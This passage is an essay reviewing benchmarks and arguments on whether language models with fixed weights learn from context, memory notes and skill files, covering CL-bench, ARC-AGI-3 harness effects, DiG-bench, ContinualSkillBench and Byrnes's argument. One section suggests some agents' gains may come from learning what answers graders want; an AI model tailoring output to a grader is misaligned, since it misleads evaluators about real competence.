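The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These scores understate the models' ability because a task counts as solved only if every criterion is met. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, with failures spread at random, would solve a typical task only about 17% of the time. The grading also adds some noise. People who checked 100 of GPT-5.1's grading judgments found more than 90% correct, but even an error rate of a few percent matters when models solve only a sixth of the tasks.

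One answer from Gemini 3 Pro came close but failed. The context was the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind, and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination, although the context and the request supplied all three.

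The researchers sorted the failures by type, and many answers had more than one.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures that ignored context | Failures that misused context | Failures with format errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
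| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

Stronger models overlook less of the context, but when they fail, they misapply it about as often as weaker models do. More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort.

Models did better when they could find a rule and apply it. Every model did better on tasks about laws and regulations, where the context reads like a reference manual, than on legal advice tasks, which required weighing evidence and reaching a judgment. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max, the gap was more than 25 percentage points. Models did worst, averaging 11.8%, when they had to discover a pattern in data or reason about a simulated environment. This fits Nesov's description of models as mostly looking things up.

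Still, most CL-bench failures seem to come from a lack of thoroughness. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements in the benchmark to their sources. The task or context stated 71.6% of them outright, and another 23.9% followed from things like validation rules and examples. Only 0.4% definitely could not be derived from the material. Twelve existing methods for helping models use their context gave little improvement over putting everything in the prompt. A model that met every stated requirement would get a high score, even without deep skill in any of the subjects.

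Scores have risen slowly. In May 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.4 as the new leader, at 27.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as eighth of 36, at 20.8%. Those results predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than their predecessors on rule-finding tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

Learning from context is partly a trained ability. In *Context-CoT* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on worked reasoning that drew its conclusions from the supplied text. The model's CL-bench score rose from 9.06% to 12.85%. Fine-tuning on the answers alone made little difference, which suggests that the model gained a better method of reading rather than extra knowledge.

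### Unfamiliar languages

Programming languages that few people use offer a simpler test, because a program either works or it doesn't. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* covers four: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. With documentation and a few examples in the prompt, models could write some correct programs, but they did far worse than in common languages. The researchers then had a model attempt problems, checked its solutions by hand, and added a few relevant correct ones to later prompts alongside the documentation. Accuracy rose from 16.67% to 30.82% on one set of problems in Pyth and from 51% to 65% on another set in Minipy.

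Work on human languages suggests the same conclusion. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and very little text online. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in its context, could translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) later found that nearly all the benefit for the models it tested came from the book's translated example sentences, while the explanations of grammar contributed almost nothing.

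We would expect this if in-context learning relies heavily on matching new problems to similar old ones. A student who had mastered the grammar could build sentences unlike any in the book. However, these models are at least two generations old. Newer ones reason at length before they answer, which should help them apply an explanation.

### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence that models can learn something new in a session comes from games whose rules they aren't given. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of such games, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, and must work out what these do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

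Each game has at least six levels. The first level is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers allowed only assumptions they consider universal, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To make sure the games differed, they checked whether a single program could solve two of them and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also ran a million random moves to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

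*Schema* (2026) gives the number of games as 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for competitions. The score rewards efficiency as well as success. For each completed level it compares h, the number of actions in the human baseline, with a, the number the model took:

level score = min(1, (h/a)²)

A model that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for that level, and later levels count for more. Thinking doesn't count as an action. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's September analysis uses the median player who completed the level. At least one person solved each game, but the typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

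In the results published at launch, the best frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The foundation revised *ARC-AGI-3* in April, and Claude Opus 4.6 led in the new version with 0.50%. By September the results were very different.

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
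| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the program that shows the model each new frame and passes its moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as minimal and the same for every company's models. The model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises older parts of a long conversation (compaction).

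*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains why this matters. The official harness discarded the reasoning behind each move once the move was made. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest moves. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

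Astra shows the same effect even more clearly. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness and reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from how much of its earlier work the model could still use. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well Astra writes notes for itself.

Chollet has accepted this kind of help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that any customer can use. An earlier test with Duke University supports his objection. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points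 out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large gain.

### Deep skill or fast rule-finding?

Astra needed little experience to do this. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Its staff also found that Astra had invented a compact notation for its notes, in which a short line of symbols could record the lengths of several moving parts or a sequence of planned moves. Astra's performance is evidence against the claim that models with fixed weights can't learn new things efficiently.

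It is much weaker evidence about deep skills. The designers wanted people to finish each game within about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes. ARC Prize recruited its roughly 500 testers from the general public, without regard to puzzle-solving experience. No one needs long practice to do well, so the games can't test the skills that long practice produces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize agrees, but notes that the games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, and does not regard Astra as having human-level general intelligence.

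An experiment on a similar set of games separates finding the rules from playing well. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) has 70 games made only of short strings of text, so that difficulty reading grids can't hold a model back. The rules and goals are hidden and can be odd. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, a certain symbol triples the effect of an action performed on top of it, which lets the player make a bridge long enough to cross a barrier. Many games include a sandbox for experiments.

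Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When the researchers gave it a short description of each game's rules and goal, with no advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox. Once the model knew the rules, there was hardly anything left to learn. In chess, by contrast, a player who knows only the rules still loses badly to an experienced one. A benchmark for deep skill would need new games for which this is also true of models.

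Models are getting better at finding rules too. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games without being told anything. At least one person won each of them on a first attempt, which shows that the games are fair but doesn't give an average human score. On levels that both finished, people and Gemini took about the same number of steps. The tests ended in August 2026, before Astra came out.

Some of the progress may come from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or otherwise, with its two earlier benchmarks, for which developers could generate huge numbers of practice tasks. One clue was that Gemini 3 used the colour code of those tasks in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares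 its ARC-AGI-3 results with those on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8.

Prime Agent, a system built on Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but when Battleday and colleagues tested it on the 20 hardest DiG-bench games, it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness. Strong results on one kind of hidden-rule game therefore don't carry over fully to another. If practice on similar games explains part of the gain, Astra still learns about the particular game during a session, but it relies on a general skill of exploring games that it acquired in training.

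### Longer and more interdependent contexts

To learn a whole profession from its context, a model would have to take in far more than the rules of a small game. On CL-bench, all the models for which Dou and colleagues plotted results solved fewer tasks as inputs grew longer, at both low and high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell the most, by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The type of task explains part of the drop, since tasks that require models to find patterns in data are the hardest and also have the longest inputs on average. The researchers also noticed that weaker models tended to lose track of information as the context grew.

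Models also need to track how the pieces of a context depend on one another. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that it had trouble following a chain of causes across a long context. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tests ten models on 405 tasks from messy everyday material, such as group chats and scattered records of a person's activities. The best model solved 19.3% and the average was 13.8%. A model that finds the right line in a group chat may still need to work out who said it, whether somebody later corrected it and what the others were joking about.

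The way attention works helps explain both problems. The shares of attention that a head gives to tokens always add up to one, so every extra token competes with the useful ones, and a token that is almost the right match can take most of the attention. Finding a single fact requires one good match, but applying a dozen rules that refer to each other requires a chain of matches, each using the result of the one before. A token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how long this chain can be. For a longer chain, the model has to write out intermediate steps and read them back, which adds chances for error and makes the context even longer.

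Training probably contributes too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in an interview that models may do worse on long contexts because developers trained them on shorter ones. Patel takes this to mean that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically extend to long ones. It could equally mean that developers can fix the problem by training on longer contexts, at a higher cost.

Shortening the context can help. OpenAI found that its models do slightly worse when the window is nearly full, and GPT-5.6 Sol played better when the harness summarised old moves than when it kept only the most recent text. But a summary loses detail that the model might need later. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives systems 301 tasks in six sequences. Plain in-context learning took the top two places among 12 systems, narrowly ahead of the coding agent Claude Code.

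## Notes, retrieval and skill files

An agent is a model that can take actions such as running commands or searching the web. External memory lets it carry what it learned from one session to the next. This works well for facts, preferences and fixed procedures, but there is much less evidence that it helps agents solve harder problems.

### The memory cycle

Most external memories follow the same cycle. The agent attempts a task, judges the result, writes a note or a program, and stores it. When a new task arrives, it retrieves whatever looks relevant and applies it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built an agent of this kind and described its behaviour with a formula:

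π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here s is the current situation, M is the memory, and the sum runs over the stored cases c. The retrieval rule μ gives the chance of picking each case, and p is the chance that the model takes action a after reading it. Together they give π, the chance that the whole system takes that action. Experience adds to M and can improve μ, but p stays the same because the weights are frozen. Memory therefore helps only by giving the model better text to read, so it can't enable the model to do a task that the model would fail whatever text it read.

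Each step can lose something. The agent learns only from what it tries, so if it always fixes a certain bug the same way, its notes will never include a better fix.

Agents can find it hard to judge their own solutions and notes. *ARCMEMO* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) stores ideas from solved puzzles, and it needs some feedback on whether a solution is right, because a lesson drawn from a wrong solution would pass the mistake on. Puzzles come with examples that the agent can check its answer against, but most office work doesn't. In *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised its own written instructions over four rounds. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply when the model had only its own review to go on, but it kept rising when the model could question a teacher that had seen expert instructions.

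In games, an agent also has to work out which move caused a loss. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, found that Memento's method barely worked when they applied it directly to board games. Their own system, REAPER, comments on every move after the game and periodically condenses the comments into a few rules. It made GPT-5 nano, a small model, substantially better at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

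A written note can be too narrow or too general. One of Ho and colleagues' early notes combined counting, drawing columns and sorting, which would be little help with a puzzle that needed only the sorting. Zhong and colleagues saw the opposite problem. Instructions that Sonnet wrote from one example of an office task led to 57% accuracy, but those it wrote from three examples led to only 23%, probably because it left out details to cover all three.

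Zhou and colleagues point out that most systems keep adding cases to their store and never remove any, until the burden of searching them outweighs the benefit. Faulty entries can also do repeated harm. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by testing each revised entry on an invented task and restoring the old version if the new one fails.

Retrieval can miss the right entry because two tasks may use the same words but need different methods. *Memento-Skills* reports a test with 140 requests in which simple word matching ranked the right entry first 32% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard program that compares meanings and 60% for a version trained to predict which entry would work. In full trials, the trained version's first choice was suitable for 58% of tasks, yet the agent solved 80%. The agent therefore solved at least 22% of all tasks without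 a suitable first choice, and it may not have needed the memory for those.

Finally, the agent has to use what it retrieves. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, it used 88% of the instructions experts wrote, but only 60% of those written with a teacher's help. Frequent use doesn't guarantee success, either. With one method, the agent used the instructions 84% of the time, but its accuracy was among the lowest.

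### Forms of memory, and why code can carry more

The main forms differ in what they keep and in how it reaches the model.

| Form | What it holds | When the model uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session summary | The model's account of a long session | When the context window fills up | Drops details and the reasons for decisions |
| Project instruction file | Standing preferences and pointers to documents | At the start of every session | Has to stay short, and goes out of date |
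| Skill file | When to use a procedure, its steps and background knowledge | When a task seems to match | The model may overlook or misapply it |
| Stored case | A past task, what the agent did and how it turned out | When a new task looks similar | The model must work out which parts still apply |
| Code or tool library | Programs that carry out a procedure | When the model calls one | Covers only what someone could specify exactly |

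The forms overlap. A project instruction file may point to longer documents, and a skill file can come in a folder with programs.

Prose conveys less skill than code because the model has to interpret it and carry out the steps every time. If a procedure has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the whole procedure correctly 37% of the time. A program does the same thing on every run. It can also do calculations that the model couldn't do reliably however well someone explained them, and the model can still use the results, just as a driver can follow a satnav's directions without being able to work out the shortest route.

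Agents rarely take advantage of this when they write skill files. Zhong and colleagues found that a third of the expert-written skills included scripts, compared with at most about 1% of the model-written ones. This may be one reason the expert skills worked better, though the researchers didn't test the effect of scripts separately.

Code can capture fewer skills than prose because someone has to state the procedure exactly. That is easy for converting a file but very hard for choosing the funniest minute of an interview, where a few good examples may be the best thing to store.

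### Gains on new problems

A memory's value is best measured on tasks that differ from those it came from. Ho and colleagues ran such a test with ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers filled a memory with ideas from hand-written solutions to 160 puzzles, then gave 100 different puzzles to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

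The notes came in two kinds. One was a loose suggestion of what to do in a given situation. The other was modeled on programming, with blanks to fill in for each idea and a description of what it could combine with. For example, an entry for sorting objects left open what to sort them by. Before each puzzle, a model chose which ideas to include in the prompt.

With two attempts per puzzle, o4-mini scored 55.2% without memory, 56.7% with the loose notes and 59.3% with the structured ones. The score without memory had a standard deviation of 3.2 points over three runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain disappeared when the prompt included all the ideas instead of a few relevant ones.

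The gain also shrank when the model had more attempts. With the most attempts and retries, o4-mini solved 73 of the 100 puzzles without memory and scored 75.5 with the structured notes. Ho and colleagues explain that a model with more attempts can rediscover the ideas itself. The notes did let the model combine old ideas in new ways, which is more than repeating a procedure. But they mostly helped it find solutions faster, and it could have found those solutions anyway, so the gain is weak evidence of greater competence.

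Memento stored plans for researching questions on the web, including plans that had failed. GPT-4.1 made a new plan after reading similar cases, and another OpenAI model carried it out with search and other tools. The system scored highly on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and tool use, with 87.9% on the validation questions within three attempts and 79.4% on the private test. Those scores reflect the whole system, including its tools. The memory's effect is better measured on types of question that the stored cases didn't come from, where it added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. Since the cases held plans, this gain most likely came from reusing ways of searching.

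*Memento-Skills* went further and let the agent rewrite its stored skills, each a folder of instructions and code. After a failure, the agent identified the skill most responsible and revised it, or wrote a new one if the old one kept failing. The researchers compared this agent with a version that could retrieve skills and receive feedback but couldn't revise anything. Both used Gemini 3.1 Flash.

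On GAIA, the full system scored 66.0% on 65 new questions and the simpler one scored 52.3%. The full system's success rate had risen from 65.1% to 91.6% during training, but there it was retrying the same 100 questions after a judge with the correct answers had explained its mistakes. It did not use most of its improved skills in the test because no test question was similar enough.

The gain was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The full system answered 38.7% of 342 new questions correctly, and the simpler one 17.9%. Here the full system often reused skills, such as applying one refined on a biology question to another biology question. Better methods for a subject are closer to real competence than stored answers are. The comparison may overstate the gain from learning, since the full system had already answered 30.8% of the training questions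 correctly in its first round, before it had much chance to learn.

The researchers also give a limit on how far such a system can fall short of the best possible performance:

shortfall ≤ C × (ε(r) + δ)

Here r is how far a new task can be from the nearest stored skill, ε(r) is the error the model makes in adapting a skill over that distance, δ is the retrieval error, and C is a constant that depends on the rewards. Storing more skills makes r smaller, so the model has less adapting to do. *Memento-Skills* mentions that r shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of stored skills and d is the number of independent ways in which tasks can vary. Halving r therefore takes 2^d times as many skills, which is four times as many if tasks vary in two ways and about a million times as many if they vary in twenty. Storing skills is therefore a good way to learn a job with limited variety,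 but in a more varied field the model has to do most of the adapting itself.

### How well agents write their own skills

Zhong and colleagues' benchmark shows how much a frozen model can gain from skill files written by experts. It has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms and checking software for known security flaws, with 100 variants in all. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could rarely do without skill files but could do with the experts' files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 10.2% of the variants without any skill file and 74.5% with the experts' files.

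When models wrote the files, the results were much worse. The researchers tried six models and four methods, from writing a file in one go to revising it with a teacher's help. Average accuracy was between 27% and 31%, depending on the method. The best combination of model and method reached 38.8%, an improvement less than half as large as the one from the experts' files. Stronger models didn't reliably write better files. With the simplest method, accuracy was 28% using Claude Opus 4.6's files and 39% using those of the cheaper Sonnet.

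The files worked about as well on new variants as on the variant the model had seen when it wrote them, so they weren't too closely tied to that example. Their main fault was leaving out important steps. They helped most where the work followed a clear routine, as in software engineering and office tasks. In one small category, which included tidying files and running a simulation, they made results worse overall. The gains came from procedures, and the benchmark wasn't designed to test whether an agent could progress to harder work.

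Training a model to write notes may help. *From Player to Master* (2026) tested agents that updated their notes after each game against an opponent. When models were only told to keep notes, the notes helped a little at rock-paper-scissors and mostly did harm at a form of poker. A model trained to write notes did better at both. *MEMO* (2026) reports that notes and improved prompts greatly raised win rates in five text games, using 19 times fewer games than reinforcement learning. Notes can evidently improve play quickly, although a higher win rate in these games may still be far from mastery.

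*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether experience builds up. The researchers arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics) from easier to harder, so that later tasks could draw on skills from earlier ones. They compared an agent that started afresh on every task with one that kept its earlier work and feedback and could write or revise skill files after each task. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7.

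Keeping experience raised the average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, and by 16% overall, compared with starting afresh. But the skill files may have contributed very little. In three of the fields, the researchers also tested the two stronger models with all their earlier work and feedback in context but no skill files. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.469 for starting afresh, 0.585 with the context alone and 0.582 with skill files as well.

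The files did help with fixed procedures and answers that had to take an exact form. On open-ended tasks, the agent usually did better with the context alone, perhaps because the files made it stick to earlier solutions. Retrieving records of earlier tasks also seems to work less well than keeping everything in context, according to preliminary tests that one of the researchers described in an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*.

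Some of the larger gains may come from the agents learning what kind of answer the grader wanted. In finance, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on numerical questions doubled, from 0.417 to 0.833. On open-ended tasks, which included many of the hardest, its score rose by only 0.01 to 0.04 in every field except healthcare, where it rose by 0.125. Healthcare is the best evidence that the agents learned something deeper, because both stronger models gave better open-ended answers there, although the feedback may have taught them which points graders look for. GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

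### Are good notes enough?

The best-known case against relying on notes is Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The first student tries to play until her first mistake, when the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play a piece by Charlie Parker without ever having touched a saxophone. None of the students will learn to play, however good the notes become, and Patel thinks users who try to teach a model by improving its prompt are in the teacher's position.

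He also describes two failures from his own work. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad. They become good after he has rewritten a few paragraphs and shown it the results, but the model loses this sense of his taste when the session ends. In the second case, after Claude Code summarised a long session, it would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on, because the summary left out why it had been made.

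The coding failure is shallow, since a sentence explaining the reason would have prevented it. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores likewise shows how much can depend on preserving earlier reasoning. The essay example is harder to fix, because Patel might struggle to describe his taste in words. An agent could save each paragraph before and after he rewrote it, which would keep more information than a list of rules. But his description suggests that even a helpful editor would need more than a handful of examples to understand what his audience likes.

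The saxophone analogy fits deep skills better than ordinary work. A new student can't control her breath or fingers, and reading won't change that. A fresh copy of a model is more like an experienced musician who has never seen a particular piece and would find a page of notes from the last performer very useful. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that for most useful tasks, problems other than the inability to learn on the job were holding models back, such as poor performance as agents.

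The essay that Nesov criticised makes the case for notes in more detail. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories that it will always need, along with full documentation that it can look up later. The author makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how long the agent could keep adding memories. A window of a million tokens, with half reserved for the current task, has room for 500,000 tokens of memories. An agent that did ten tasks a day and wrote 1,000 tokens of memories for each would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer might have released a new model, which would inherit the notes, shorten them and carry on. The notes would preserve what the agent knew about its employer, while each new model would improve its general ability.

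The author thinks this works only moderately well so far because models are bad at writing and using notes. To write a good note, a model has to work out what a fresh copy won't already know. Models also apply notes where they don't belong. For example, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would mention a note whether or not it was relevant. The author proposes training models on the whole cycle. One copy would do a task and write notes, other copies would use them on similar and unrelated tasks, and all their results would count towards the reward. The author hadn't tested this, but the trained note writer in *From Player to Master* suggests the general idea is sound.

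This argument is strong for much office work. The expert-written skill files show that the right text can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and better models may learn to write such text themselves. The argument is weaker for a field that practitioners are still inventing. A new model will be better at what its developers trained it on, which may not include that field, and it can draw on the previous model's experience only through what that model was able to write down.

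### A chess player's notes

The following chess example illustrates the limit. It is hypothetical, because nobody seems to have published a test in which an agent keeps notes on its own chess losses and continues playing. Suppose an agent loses four games and writes one note after each.

| What went wrong | The agent's note | What a fresh copy gains |
|---|---|---|
| The program rejected a move in the wrong format | Write moves in the form e2e4 | It can follow this at once, in every game |
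| After 1 e4 e5 2 Bc4 Nc6 3 Qh5 Nf6, White's queen took on f7 with checkmate | Answer 3 Qh5 with 3...g6 | It avoids this trap when the same moves occur |
| Its last rook left the back rank, and an enemy rook gave checkmate there | Before moving that rook, check that the king has an escape square | It avoids the mistake if it remembers to check and sees the threat |
| It exchanged queens and reached a lost endgame | Don't exchange queens if the endgame is lost | Almost nothing, unless it can already tell which endgames are lost |

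The first note transfers completely. The second is just as reliable but covers very little. If White brings the queen to f3 instead of h5, the queen threatens the same checkmate, but the knight move that lost the earlier game is now a good reply because it blocks the queen's path. A copy that remembered only to avoid the knight move would be worse off. A broader note about defending f7 would cover both cases, but the copy would have to work out the right defence.

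The fourth note is true but almost useless. To apply it, a player has to judge a position several moves ahead, which strong players learn to do from thousands of games. More notes about endgames would help only a little. Models have probably read many chess books in training, and some models, including GPT-5.2, still play badly. Storing the right move for every position won't work either, because with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are roughly 800,000 ways to play the next two moves on each side.

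Rada and Lisý's results are consistent with this. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, without any memory, on simple games. All three played perfectly at Nim, where players take objects from piles and a short formula gives the best move. At Connect Four, which requires looking ahead, each lost all ten games against a search program of moderate strength. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) suggests that models also have trouble with positions unlike those likely to be in their training data.

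The nearest experiment on chess itself is *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026). It used six automatic methods to improve the instructions and examples in a chess prompt, working from 559 puzzles, and tested the resulting prompts on another 559. Some methods learned from written feedback much like the third note above, such as advice to reconsider checks, captures and threats. Across eight frozen models, some scores rose, some stayed the same and some fell. Part of any gain could come from formatting, since 9% of one model's answers contained an illegal or unreadable move even though the prompt listed every legal one.

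An agent that can write code could instead write a program that tries each legal move, looks several moves ahead and picks the move with the best result, then leave later copies instructions to use it. With enough work the program would become a chess engine, and the agent would play far better than it could with any collection of advice. The skill would be in the program, which is good enough for someone who only wants to win games. Nesov's research project lacks the exact rules that such a program needs, so its assistant would have to make the difficult judgements itself.

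## Could a model with fixed weights learn a deep skill at all?

Better training might fix many of the failures in tests of context and notes. But Byrnes argues that no practical model with fixed weights can do what a long course of learning does, however long its context and however good its notes. He accepts that such a model could in principle, and researchers have built small transformers that run a learning algorithm without changing their weights. Nobody has shown that this works for anything as hard as chess.

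### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's example is a deep Q-network learning Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The network estimates how many points each move will lead to in the long run, and the program usually plays the move with the highest estimate. The network's weights start out random. As the program plays, it adjusts them so that the estimates fit what happened, and it gradually becomes good at the game.

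Suppose a developer records a million steps of this process, trains a transformer to predict each next move, then freezes the transformer and lets it play. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played in ways its teacher never had. His reasoning has five steps:

1. A learning agent becomes expert through a long series of weight updates, with later updates building on earlier ones.
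2. Once the developer freezes the imitator, only its context and its activations (the temporary numbers it computes from that context) can change.
3. To keep improving as the agent would, the imitator would have to reproduce in its activations what millions of updates do to the agent's weights.
4. The functions that a transformer can compute do not, in practice, include such a process.
5. The imitator will therefore not go far beyond what it has seen.

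Premises 1 to 3 follow from how the two systems work, so the argument depends on premise 4. Byrnes supports it by comparing the transformer with an ideal learner that has unlimited computing power. The ideal learner could consider every possible program and would eventually find the deep Q-network, whereas training a transformer can only find the closest match among the functions that transformers can compute. Running one large learning algorithm already takes a lot of computing power, and Byrnes thinks running a huge number of them to find the right one is impractical. He says that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms choose among options that can be specified in about 100 bits, far fewer bits than the code for a whole algorithm would take.

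This is a good argument against finding an exact copy of the deep Q-network. But as one reader told Byrnes, a rough approximation that kept learning would be enough. Byrnes replies that millions of updates build on one another, and that the only practical way to find out their result is to carry them out. This is a plausible intuition about what transformers can do, but it isn't a proof.

### Two thought experiments

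Byrnes also imagines putting a giant textbook in a model's context, on an entirely new science unlike anything in its training data. He thinks the model could not understand the field, criticise it or build on it.

Byrnes describes a version that someone could test. A developer would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data and train a new model on the rest. The model would then get linear algebra textbooks in its context, along with hard questions that the books don't directly answer. Linear algebra is a good choice because its concepts build on one another. For example, nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A person who started with no linear algebra could make progress after weeks or months with the same books. Byrnes predicts the model would fail, and says nobody has done the experiment.

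In his other thought experiment, Byrnes takes Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" literally. He seals the geniuses off from the world, with a virtual reality to live in, for the equivalent of 100 years. He expects that whoever opened the doors afterward would find new sciences and schools of philosophy. He argues that copies of a frozen language model would not produce these, even with very long contexts. He allows that future models might match what the people could do in one minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

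One reader objected that people need data too, and that babies sealed in a room for a century would not even learn to talk. Scientists sealed in a room would have no new measurements of the physical world, so much of their progress would have to be in subjects like mathematics. But people invented language and mathematics with nobody to teach them, and this is the ability Byrnes has in mind. Both thought experiments explain his view well but add no evidence for it, because someone who disagrees will predict a different outcome.

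### Algorithm distillation

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports an experiment close to what Byrnes describes. The researchers ran reinforcement learning programs on many tasks and saved each program's whole history, from its first poor attempts to near-perfect play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because play improves over a history, the transformer has to choose slightly better actions than those in its context to predict accurately. The researchers then froze its weights and gave it new tasks.

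In one environment, Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 by 9 grid and must find a goal it can't see. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the goal stays in the same place across episodes. Another hides a key and a door. There are 6,561 combinations of their positions, and the transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000. A third shows the agent images of a maze with a hidden platform. The frozen transformer improved with practice in all three. It needed less experience than the programs it had imitated, although they eventually scored slightly higher. Its context had to hold two to four episodes for it to learn nearly perfect play.

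A LessWrong post, *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, gives a simpler explanation. Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so a model needs only one rule: return to the spot where an earlier episode was rewarded, or wander if none was. This explanation is also consistent with the failure of a second transformer, which the team trained only on expert play. Experts always reach the goal, so that transformer never saw an unrewarded episode and couldn't learn how to respond to one.

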